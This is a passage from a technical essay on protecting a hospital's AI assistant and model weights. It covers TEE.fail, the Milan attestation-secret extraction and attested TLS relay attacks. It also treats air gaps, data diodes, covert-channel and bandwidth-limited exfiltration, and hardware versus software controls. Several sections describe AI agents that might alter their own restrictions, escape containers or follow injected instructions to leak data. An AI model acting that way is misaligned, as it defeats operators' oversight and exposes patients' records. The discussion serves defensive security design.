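Confidential computing assumes that nobody hostile can tamper with the running hardware. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that a server's memory traffic can be monitored with second-hand equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, so the assumption had seemed fairly safe for years. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system kernel, which a malicious cloud operator would have anyway.

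The attack exploited the way server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repetition, and the repetition while a signature was being computed was enough to reveal the signing key. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, and the server version had to cover a terabyte.

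The researchers extracted the provisioning certification key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for unprotected software. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and they ran the front end of a language model unprotected while it passed every check. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys belonging to a program inside the virtual machine, even though AMD's feature for hiding encrypted bytes was available. That feature hides the bytes from the hypervisor but not from a probe on the memory bus.

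A forged report is worse for the hospital than a tampered server, because the forger doesn't need physical access to the hospital's machine, so locking the data centre doesn't stop him. He can extract a signing key from a server he owns and use it to sign a report that contains the hospital's approved measurement. If the key service accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, it will send him the notes key.

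### Whether "out of scope" is an answer

Intel and AMD replied, as they had said before the attack, that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models (the attackers their products are supposed to withstand). Intel also told the researchers that a software update can't change the encryption in existing processors. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, argue that TEE.fail and similar attacks confirm that the manufacturers were right to exclude physical attacks.

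AMD has started to address some physical attacks. After researchers showed that a memory module could misreport its size and so expose protected pages, AMD added a start-up check and included its result in the attestation report. A later attack, Battering RAM, evaded start-up checks by interfering only once the machine was running.

The manufacturers' reply is accurate, but how reassuring it is depends on whom the customer distrusts. In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that customers must still trust this company with the hardware, even though the design treats its hypervisor as untrusted.

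That division makes sense if the hospital fears an intruder in the cloud company's management software, a dishonest administrator who works remotely, or another customer on the same server, because none of them can attach a probe to the server. It makes much less sense if the hospital distrusts the company itself, which has the control of the kernel and the access to the hardware that TEE.fail requires. In that case, "out of scope" means that the product doesn't offer the protection the hospital wanted.

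The problem is harder for people who don't know who the host is. Rezabek and colleagues observe that attestation shows what code is running but not where. A patient using an AI service can check that it runs the advertised software on a genuine chip, but can't tell whether that chip is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage. They propose combining the processor's report with evidence from a second security chip that the cloud provider certifies. They built a version on Google Cloud and argue that a large provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own machines.

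This argument seems reasonable for a large cloud company, but it requires trusting the host again. It would help a hospital that distrusts a start-up renting Google's machines, but only if the hospital trusts Google.

Chuang and colleagues also suggest keeping a list of processors known to be in secure places. AMD's reports can identify the chip, but some cloud providers use an alternative signing key that omits this, so the hospital would have to check which key signs its reports. The list would stop a forger who takes a key from his own server. To guard against the host as well, the hospital would probably have to own the machine and lock it in its own building, where burglars and staff could still attack it physically.

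### The Milan attack and the secret inside the chip

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used only software, so the manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover this attack. They assumed an attacker who has full control of the host and can rewrite its firmware through ordinary management tools, which SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand.

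AMD had prepared for flaws in its firmware. In an older design, every version of the firmware signed with the same key, so an attacker could reinstall a flawed old version, steal the key and pose as the latest version. SEV-SNP derives a different key for each version. In simplified form, the chip starts from its root secret $s_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version 20 receives a key based on $s_{20}$. It can compute $s_{19}$ and all lower-numbered values from $s_{20}$, but it would have to reverse the hash function to get $s_{21}$. An attacker who takes over version 20 can therefore sign only as version 20 or older, and a key service that requires at least version 21 will refuse the attacker's requests.

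The scheme depends on the root secret staying secret, but two flaws in Milan together exposed it. The first was in the code that starts the secure processor and let an attacker run their own program there under old firmware. AMD had listed this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. The second was in the chip's fuses, tiny circuits that store permanent values. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the secret but hadn't properly blocked it from altering them, which gave Shen and Qin two separate ways to recover the secret. With $s_{255}$, they could compute the key for any version and forge a report that listed the newest firmware.

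AMD published a security brief about the start-up flaw in May 2026. In a reply about the fuses that Shen and Qin reproduce, AMD said an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack first requires the start-up flaw, which AMD had already disclosed.

The dependency is real, but AMD's reply overlooks the purpose of the versioned keys, which is to limit the damage when somebody takes over old firmware. The start-up code is also permanent, so AMD can't correct it in chips already sold. AMD's fix for SEV-SNP customers had been to let them verify through attestation that a machine runs newer firmware, but someone with the root secret can forge that information. The brief also recommends protecting the memory chip that holds the firmware. This is useful to an owner worried about tampering before delivery, but not to a tenant, who can't protect the chip and can't rely on a hostile host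 to do it.

The attack has limits. Shen and Qin demonstrated it on Milan, and AMD has since released newer generations. Each processor family has its own intermediate certificate, so the hospital's key service could refuse all Milan machines, which may be the simplest response. AMD can also revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but it first has to learn about the compromise, and a host that extracts the secret from its own server is unlikely to report it. Shen and Qin have published the complete exploit code.

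### Attested TLS and the wrong machine

Even if the chips are secure, the key service must check that the machine described in the attestation report is the one it is connected to. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys and the server normally presents a certificate for its name. In attested TLS, the server also proves what software it runs, and some versions send the attestation evidence in place of the certificate.

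In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed such protocols mathematically and found that none of them verified the server's identity. An attacker who controls the network can therefore divert a connection to any other server that runs the same approved software in a trusted execution environment. If he has compromised one such server anywhere in the world, he can divert connections meant for all the others to it.

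*TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way for organisations to vouch for their own machines, argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine vulnerable to physical attack. After TEE.fail, an attacker can set up such a machine cheaply. The Milan attack suggests that an attacker might not need physical access.

CVE-2026-33697, the public record of a flaw with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, concerns a different attack called a relay, in which the attacker gets genuine evidence from the real server and presents it on a connection that ends at his own machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes the two attacks together. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists the affected product as Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors.

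Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet discovered the flaw, and their paper appears at the ESORICS 2026 security conference. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection during the handshake. None of the seven prevented relays. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), summarises the results.

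A relay attack's difficulty depends on what the evidence contains. If it contains only a random number from the client, the attacker can pass that number on to the real server. If it contains the server's public key, he also needs the matching private key. He could get it if something outside the protected machine supplies the key while the machine is running, or if a bug leaks it (Sardar, 2026). The condition $r = H(pk, c)$ in the hospital's release rule has the same weakness. An attacker with the private key for $pk$ could relay a genuine report that satisfies every part of the rule, and the hospital would send him the notes key.

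Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and reports that it applied to all current products that attest during the handshake, including Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from another vendor, Anjuna, objects to headlines about a broken trust mechanism, arguing that the researchers broke one way of constructing a protocol and that the hardware and attestation itself are still sound. That is fair, and because the fault is in the protocol, software can fix it, unlike the deterministic encryption behind TEE.fail. But a customer who followed one of these protocols correctly could still have sent data to the wrong machine.

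Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is of limited use because the scores partly reflect what manufacturers agree to count as a flaw. TEE.fail, for example, has no score, but that is not good evidence that it is harmless.

The draft recommends that developers attest after the handshake, when both sides share a secret that the evidence can include. One supplier, Privasys, made that change in September 2026, and a vulnerable proposal was withdrawn in July. According to the draft's analysis, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable in September. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that needs no changes to existing applications. It attests that the server's temporary key material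 for the connection originated inside the protected machine, and it holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds.

A separate IETF draft recommends that attestation add to the usual check of a server's identity and never replace it. It also recommends that the evidence include an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to the machine, so that a diverted connection would show the wrong identifier. The hospital's key service should therefore check an ordinary certificate as well as the attestation report, and compare the identifier with the expected machine's, before it releases the key to the notes.

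## Air gaps, one-way links and limits on outgoing bandwidth

A key service that checks the certificate, the attestation report and the machine's identifier still sends its key over a network. Once the assistant has decrypted the notes with that key, they can be sent out over the same network. Other barriers remove the connection, make it one-way or limit its outgoing bandwidth.

### Barriers that don't read the data

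An air gap is the absence of any wired or wireless connection between a computer or network and the outside. Creating one involves disconnecting network cables, disabling wireless interfaces and forbidding USB connections, according to *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), a study of leaks from isolated computers. A data diode is a link that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. A hardware-limited output rate is a cap on the bits per second that can leave a system, set by a physical limit such as a cable's capacity.

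These barriers work the same way whatever the data contains. A permission filter depends on correctly identifying who is asking and which ward a note belongs to, so a stolen token or a wrong label can defeat it. An air gap depends on neither, and no injected instruction can make the assistant send notes over a link that doesn't exist. The drawback is that these barriers stop or slow legitimate traffic, such as a nurse's message to the pharmacy, along with stolen notes.

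### A one-way link and a one-way rule

Data diodes are usually optical. The sending side has a light source but no detector, the receiving side has a detector but no light source, and a single fibre joins them. Even someone who controls the software on both sides can't send anything backwards, because the hardware lacks the parts to do so.

A firewall, which admits or blocks network traffic according to rules, is a weaker guarantee of one-way flow than the diode. The hospital could let its notes server open connections to a backup site and block every connection that the backup site tries to open. But TCP, the protocol that most such transfers use, requires the receiver to acknowledge what it gets, so data flows both ways on each permitted connection, and an intruder at the backup site could put other data in the replies. An administrator can also change the firewall's rules, and a flaw in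 the firewall can defeat them. This makes the firewall a software permission system rather than hardware enforcement like the diode.

Over a true one-way link, the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived intact, so it includes extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. A nurse also can't converse with an assistant over a single diode, because a question and its answer travel in opposite directions. A second diode facing the other way would allow the conversation, but the notes could also leak out through it.

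The direction of a diode determines what it protects. If it points into the notes network, laboratory results can enter but nothing can leave by that link. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) suggests using diodes to protect a monitoring system's logs. The logs pass through the diode to a separate network with no other connection, so an intruder on the monitored machine can't edit them afterward. With this setup, the Ubiquiti developer who set logs to expire after a day would also have needed access to the separate network. He could still have sent it false entries, because a diode doesn't block false or malicious data.

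### How long a theft takes

Suppose a secret has $S$ bits and the only channel out carries at most $C$ bits per second. After $t$ seconds at most $Ct$ bits have left, so taking the whole secret requires

$$t \ge \frac{S}{C}$$

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, likewise points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can steal no more than that, whatever the method. The table applies this limit to four secrets at two speeds.

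| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 megabit per second | At 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte of model weights | 8,000,000,000,000 | 93 days | about 250 years |
| 100,000 patient files of one megabyte each | 800,000,000,000 | 9 days | 25 years |
| One such patient file | 8,000,000 | 8 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.26 seconds |

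A rate limit protects data that is large and of little use in small pieces. Model weights are the best example. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* contrasts them with dissidents' emails and source code, which are much smaller. The hospital's full collection of notes falls in between. Copying the notes of all 100,000 patients would take nine days, which might be long enough for someone to notice, but the first patient's file would be gone in eight seconds, and stopping the theft after that would not help that patient. The limit is practically useless for protecting a key, because a key is so small.

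The bound is exact, but its inputs are easy to get wrong. $S$ is the amount of data the thief needs, which can be much less than the size of the file. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still perform decently at that precision. In models made of many specialised parts, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which cuts the 93 days to about nine. As the title of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests, compression reduces the protection that size provides.

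$C$ must include every route out. If there are several channels with capacities $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_n$, the bound becomes

$$t \ge \frac{S}{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}$$

A limit on outgoing data at each site gives less protection when a developer keeps identical copies of a model at many sites. If each site could send out 5% of the weights in a year, a thief who controlled 20 sites could take a different 5% from each and have the whole model within the year. The limits also don't protect copies kept outside these sites. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

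### What developers are advised to do, and what one has done

RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for model weights. Level 3 should withstand criminal groups and dishonest employees, level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary draft that builds on level 5 and aims to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

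| Proposal or practice | Isolation | Limit on outgoing data | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3 | One of several options for staff who work with weights | For flexible access, for example under 1% of the weights per year | Not specified |
| RAND, level 4 | Separate, protected installation with a few managed connections | For example 5% of the weights per year, over all connections | Hardware, such as narrow cables |
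| RAND, level 5 | Fully isolated network, or special devices that never release the weights | 50 gigabytes per month from the isolated network | Approval by several people, and small storage media |
| SL5 draft | Air-gapped network with further isolated areas for weights | Depends on the model's size, with thresholds still undecided | Hardware |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Secure computing environments | "Preliminary" controls, no published rate | Not specified |

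RAND's numbers are illustrations, and they are not all consistent. For level 3, it describes a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes per hour, so extracting one terabyte would take about 285 years. It also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could remove a terabyte in 20 months, or the tenfold smaller version in two. Level 5 allows the same total of 50 gigabytes per month. For a one-terabyte model, the careful human review that RAND requires at that level probably provides more protection than the bandwidth limit.

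Some of the experts considered rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 12,700 bits per second. A 200-word answer takes roughly 9,600 bits as plain text, so the link could carry about 114,000 answers a day. That would be ample for one hospital but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users.

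Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research and so has fewer answers to send out. They put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", areas within the larger isolated network that run only approved code. A physical cap on each enclave's outgoing data is meant to hold even if an intruder gets past every other defence undetected. The cap only delays theft, but the delay can be long. If 5% of the weights' size could leave each year, a thief would need 20 years to take a full copy, or two years to take a copy a tenth of the size, and by then the model might be worth much less.

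The draft also uses "air-gapped" more loosely than Guri does. The larger network has no outside connection, but it can span several cities over encrypted links, each protected by two encryption devices from different manufacturers. The draft leaves open whether such links can resist a determined state. Enclaves in different buildings can't be connected directly, so staff must carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted storage media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

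Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that somebody is copying model weights. The company expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would have great difficulty copying the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of its network. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether hardware or software enforces the limits. A system that detects and blocks suspicious traffic seems to be at least partly software, which an intruder with enough control might switch off.

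Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the measures as protection against attackers other than states and says that this first implementation will "almost certainly not be perfect". Anthropic has since revised the policy behind them several times, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026, so the 2025 description may not match its current limits.

Most organisations don't need measures this strict. RAND's baseline controls for designing AI systems include firewalls, guarded rooms and segmented networks, but not an air gap or a cap on output.

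### How data crosses the gap anyway

An isolated system still needs software updates and new data, and people often bring them in on removable media. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that attacked industrial control systems, crossed air gaps on infected USB drives. Another worm, Agent.BTZ, spread the same way and reportedly reached classified networks of the US Department of Defense. Guri notes that researchers have reported more than 25 malicious programs aimed at highly secured or isolated networks. A USB drive that carries such a program in can also carry data out later.

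For level 5, RAND would allow only storage media that hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and would require several people to approve each removal. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is 10 gigabytes. A disc of that size could hold 10,000 of the hospital's patient files, so the hospital would have to rely on the approvals rather than the size limit.

Repairs can also compromise an air gap. When an isolated system fails, the fastest solution may be to plug in an engineer's laptop or set up a temporary remote connection. The system then stays exposed until somebody remembers to remove the connection. RAND's strictest security level forbids connecting an outside device, even to fix a critical failure in a running service. An AI company can probably tolerate a few hours without its model, but a hospital can less easily go without its medication charts. To find forgotten connections, RAND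 recommends installing software inside the protected area that repeatedly tries to contact an outside address, since a successful attempt would show that the area isn't isolated.

Computers also emit signals that nobody intended as communication. *SmartAttack* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which researchers sent data from isolated machines through radio waves, indicator lights, magnetic fields, vibrations and heat. Guri used radio signals from a computer's memory and measured how far they carried at three speeds:

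| Speed | Greatest distance | Bits received wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 7 metres | none |
| 200 bits per second | 4.5 metres | 3–4% |
| 1,000 bits per second | 3 metres | 2–4% |

These are laboratory results from three desktop computers running Linux, with a software-controlled radio and an antenna as the receiver. The attack also requires malicious software already running on the isolated computer, so the attacker must first cross the gap by some other means, then get a receiver within a few metres. Other kinds of signal may be slower. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) notes that magnetic channels usually have limited bit rates.

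At Guri's highest speed, a thief would need about 250 years to take a terabyte of weights, but only a quarter of a second to take an encryption key and a little over two hours to take a patient's file. Correcting errors would add some time. Thieves could therefore use unintended signals to steal the same small secrets that rate limits fail to protect. Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding and for a ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones in rooms with access to protected data. A hospital ward full of phones and wireless monitors could hardly follow these rules, but the hospital's server room might.

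Finally, people cross the air gap every day and can carry information out with them. RAND's option of an isolated room for work on weights requires staff to leave electronic devices outside, on the assumption that they can carry very little in memory or on paper. That holds for a terabyte of numbers, but not for a diagnosis or a password, which a visitor can remember. RAND similarly says in a later report that a company can gather its weights in one place and secure them, but that the insights behind its algorithms are spread across code, documents and employees' expertise and are much harder to contain.

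Colleagues sometimes notice an insider threat before any technical system detects it. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

### The way out that an assistant needs

The hospital could put the model, the notes and the nurses' terminals on one isolated network, with a data diode to bring in laboratory results. Answers would reach the nurses without leaving the network, and a leak like EchoLeak, which depended on contacting an outside address, would fail. This may be the best use of an air gap in a hospital, but it rules out cloud-hosted models, doctors working from home and orders sent directly to an outside pharmacy. If the hospital adds a connection for any of these, the notes could leak through it.

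Developers who protect weights have more room, because an answer is tiny compared with the model that wrote it. One terabyte is the size of more than 800 million answers of 200 words each. Several proposals try to widen this difference:

- *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* observes that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compressing answers lets developers set a lower limit without harming users. The most capable model could sit behind the strictest limit and send only a few bits of guidance to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answer.
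- Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a summary of the results.
- *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends keeping the language model on separate machines from the servers that combine text with images or other media. The link from the model then has to carry only the model's own output.
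- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that every message leaving the server should match a request that came in, so an intruder inside can't start a transfer alone.

However, a thief may not need an exact copy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that someone who uses a model through its normal interface can gradually recover approximate weights or details of its design, or train another model to imitate its answers. The bound covers only the time needed to move a file of a given size, and an imitator could need far fewer answers than the size of the weights would suggest.

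No link speed would let the hospital's assistant send correct answers while blocking leaks, because a paragraph from the wrong patient's notes is about as long as a correct answer, and a correct answer can itself disclose a secret. At 12,700 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take 20 years to send, but a patient's file would take less than 11 minutes. Slowing the link to one bit per second would increase the time for that file to 93 days, but the assistant would then need most of a minute to send a single word.

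## The argument that hardware is harder to bypass, premise by premise

A narrow cable limits what leaves a machine even if an AI agent has taken over every program on it. A limit set in software may not survive that takeover. People who prefer hardware barriers usually have this difference in mind, and their argument has five premises:

1. Whoever controls the software that a check runs in can alter the check.
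2. AI agents hold broad rights in that same software.
3. Software cannot alter a hardware check.
4. Hardware checks are simpler than software checks, so they have fewer faults.
5. Breaking a hardware check takes physical presence, equipment and time.

If all the premises hold, an agent that works against its operator, or that follows instructions a stranger has injected, can undo a software check from the inside but not a hardware one.

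### Controls built into the chip

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) makes the case most directly. The Princeton group observes that an agent needs broad privileges to be useful and can misuse them. Because the agent runs in the same software as its restrictions, it may eventually change them, as a dishonest employee might. The group therefore wants enforcement "below the AI's attack surface", in circuits that no program can address.

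Ma and colleagues designed circuits that slow down a GPU. A language model first reads its input and then writes its output piece by piece, and these two phases strain different parts of the GPU's memory system. In simulations of NVIDIA's A100, cutting the usable part of one shared cache to an eighth reduced reading speed by 80% and writing speed by 3%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly reduced writing speed. The added circuits are tiny, but nobody has built them into a chip. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker has full use of the software and may even possess the chip, but cannot alter the circuits.

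In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) instead want to let AI developers prove to regulators or other countries how they use their chips, without revealing how they build their models. A "guarantee processor" would monitor each AI chip and check its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would either show signs of tampering or respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. In their more robust design, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, so it doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports.

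The third proposal, from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), is to spread thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each controlling an essential function such as routing data. A block starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature with a public key wired into the circuit, then raises its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops working when none are left. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 0.5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors.

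To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to defeat the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. If an attack on one block succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all $n$ blocks is $p^n$. Even an attack that works 99% of the time would almost certainly fail against 1,000 blocks:

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

If an attacker steals the authority's private key, it would unlock every block at once, so the attempts would not be independent. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

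Some writers extend this reasoning to AI governance in general. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) favours safeguards "at the substrate level" for models that anyone can download, but adds that no single layer of control addresses every threat.

### What carries over to data

All three designs restrict how much computing a chip does, not who may read a file. But the idea of a check that the agent's programs can't reach also applies to file access. NVIDIA (2026) already advertises DOCA Vault as protecting AI systems' access to files "directly in silicon". *vera bluefield 4 stx*, an independent description, explains that DOCA Vault intercepts file traffic and can use a BlueField-4, a processing unit separate from the machine's main processor, to enforce a policy.

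The strength that comes from thousands of blocks does not carry over so well. Someone who wants to run a stolen chip has to defeat nearly all the blocks, but someone who wants a patient's notes needs only one unguarded path. If $n$ paths lead to the notes and each has an independent chance $q$ of being open, the chance that at least one is open is $1-(1-q)^n$. For 100 paths that are each 99% likely to be secure, this is

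$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Repetition still helps if the hospital places several different checks one after another on the same path, because a thief must then pass all of them.

Slowing the model down is also less useful for protecting data. Cutting its speed by 80% makes a task take five times as long, which could give investigators time to stop a long cyberattack, but a reply that reveals the wrong patient's diagnosis does the same harm whether it takes six seconds or thirty.

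Another difficulty is that circuits can measure only certain things. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents through budgets, requires each budget to be in units that hardware can meter, such as tokens or tool calls. It warns that "attestation delivers facts, not semantics", so a chip can confirm how much computing an AI model used but not whether the result was harmful. Similarly, a circuit can count the bytes that leave the notes server, but it can't recognise a note about one of this nurse's patients unless a program has labelled the note first.

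### A software check on another machine

The premise that whoever controls the software that runs a check can alter the check is hard to dispute. An agent running under a programmer's account on her laptop, for example, may be able to edit the file that restricts it. But agents have broad rights in the software where the check runs only because somebody set them up that way.

The hospital could instead keep the notes database on a separate server that accepts only queries and checks the nurse's token itself. Although this check is entirely software, an agent that controlled every program on its own machine would still have no account on that server. To alter the check, it would need a flaw in the server's software or an administrator's password.

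OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents, enforces its rules outside the agent's process, where NVIDIA says the model's output can't influence them. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Airlock* that such controls are only as strong as the isolation between the agent and the program that supervises it. They cite incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines.

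Airlock puts the agent and its supervisor in two separate trusted execution environments. The agent's virtual machine has no usable network connection or disk. It must send every request to the supervisor's virtual machine, which checks the request, adds any password or key it needs, and logs it. Even if the agent took over its operating system, it would still have to go through the supervisor, as long as the chip, its firmware and the supervisor's machine remained sound. The researchers tested the design on emulated hardware, because nobody yet sold a processor with the Arm features it requires.

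This design responds to the advocates' worry, but its checks are still software. The supervisor is a version of OpenShell running on Linux, and the hardware is meant to keep the agent away from it. A second computer could do much the same, although the two machines would have to communicate over a network.

Either arrangement works only if the agent has no other route to the data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that on many operating systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, where it can be checked. Agents have no equivalent, since each tool can have its own way to reach files or the network. For example, an agent could get around the database server's check by reading a copy of the data in a forgotten backup folder.

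### What software still writes

Software can alter a hardware check if the circuit follows a list that programs constantly rewrite, but not if the circuit works without instructions.

| Barrier | What the hardware fixes | What people or programs can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Cut cable | The absence of a connection | Nothing, without physical access |
| Off-switch | The signature check and the public key | The allowance, for whoever holds the private key |
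| Princeton throttle | The circuits that slow the chip | When and how much to slow it, for whoever can trigger them |
| Guarantee processor | The processor and its enclosure | The rules and the program that checks them, with the agreed parties' approval |
| Page table | The check on each memory access | Every entry, for the core of the operating system |

The Princeton circuits come close to the ideal because no program can address them, but something has to trigger them. Ma and colleagues suggest either a signed message from a trusted authority or a detector on the chip, which would require progress in understanding what models are doing internally. An agent that can't address the circuits might still block the message or fool the detector.

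Petrie and Aarne, by contrast, want the guarantee processor to run general-purpose programs and accept updates, because rules for AI will change. Their design therefore protects a small computer and its software inside a strong enclosure. They also consider using only new firmware on existing chips, which would be quicker, but warn that someone with physical access could defeat it. An attacker can sometimes make a chip accept forged firmware by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature.

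The hospital needs rules that can change, because patients move between wards every day and nurses change jobs. A check that no software could alter could enforce only a permanent rule, such as "this machine never connects to the billing store". Any circuit that enforced the ward rule would depend on a list that somebody can edit, just as the circuit that reads a page table does.

Hardware can still block some attacks completely. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, keep an agent's signing keys in a hardware security module or a similar chip, where a program that takes over the agent's machine can't copy them. But software, and sometimes a person, has to decide which documents the chip should sign.

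### Small programs with proofs

The claim that hardware checks are simpler is true of the best examples. A data diode has almost nothing that can go wrong, and one of Petrie's security blocks is small enough for an engineer to examine completely. The claim is much less true of the hardware that protects data on most AI servers. A trusted execution environment depends on a large processor, a security processor and the firmware of both, and the Milan attack exploited flaws in these components. Airlock adds a second virtual machine with a full Linux kernel to the trusted computing base.

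Software, meanwhile, can be small. The seL4 microkernel, a minimal operating system core that leaves other services to separate programs, has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). One line of C usually becomes several instructions, but seL4 is still far smaller than the system that Anderson judged too large to analyse in 1972.

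The seL4 kernel is small enough for mathematical proof. Researchers used the program Isabelle/HOL to check a proof that seL4's C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, further proofs show that the machine code matches the C code, and that one program can't change another's data or learn from it without authorization. This comes close to the complete analysis that Anderson wanted for a reference monitor.

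*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that proving the kernel's limits on information flow took 27,756 lines of proof for 8,830 lines of C, and roughly 51 person-months, on top of the earlier proof that the code was correct. Few hospitals or AI companies would do this much work for their own permission software, but they could build on a kernel that somebody else has already verified.

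The developers of seL4 report that nobody has found a functional error in its verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since they completed the main proof in 2009. This is the project's own count, but the developers also report defects in versions without a complete proof, such as those for several processor cores, and in the parts of verified versions that the proof leaves out. The contrast suggests that the proof helped prevent errors.

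seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the limits. About 1,200 lines of start-up code lie outside the proof, and so do leaks through timing. The hardware must also work correctly, so a Rowhammer attack that flips a bit in memory could break the protection without contradicting the proof. Even the best-verified software therefore rests on hardware that nobody has verified to the same standard.

seL4's proof also assumes that devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly, so somebody has to verify their drivers too. This matters particularly for AI because a GPU is such a device, and its driver is large. seL4 would therefore suit a separate checking machine better than the server that runs the language model, though the checking machine's network card could raise the same problem. Like a page table, the kernel separates programs but doesn't separate the patient records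 inside one database, and its proof doesn't cover the database's code.

### Presence, equipment and time

Some hardware requires an attacker to be physically present with expensive tools. Disabling Petrie's blocks by cutting into the chip with a focused ion beam would take thousands of precise edits to features smaller than most such tools can resolve. Reconnecting a cut cable takes no special skill, but someone has to enter the room.

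GPUBreach, GPUThor and the attack on Milan processors defeated protections on other hardware using only software. TEE.fail required physical access, but an attacker could carry it out cheaply on their own machine.

The cost of an attack also protects computing power better than it protects data, because an attacker who wants computing power has to unlock many chips. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with perhaps $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. It could spend at most $100,000 on each, so an attack costing $200,000 per chip would be too expensive. A thief who wants the hospital's notes may have to break into only one machine, once, and might think $200,000 worth paying.

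The table lists the four attackers, the main barriers, and what each attacker would need to obtain a note that the policy forbids.

| Attacker | Role-based access control | Memory protection | Encrypted processor | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies text | An assistant that may read the note and obeys the text | The same | The same | The same, plus a way to get the text in and the reply out |
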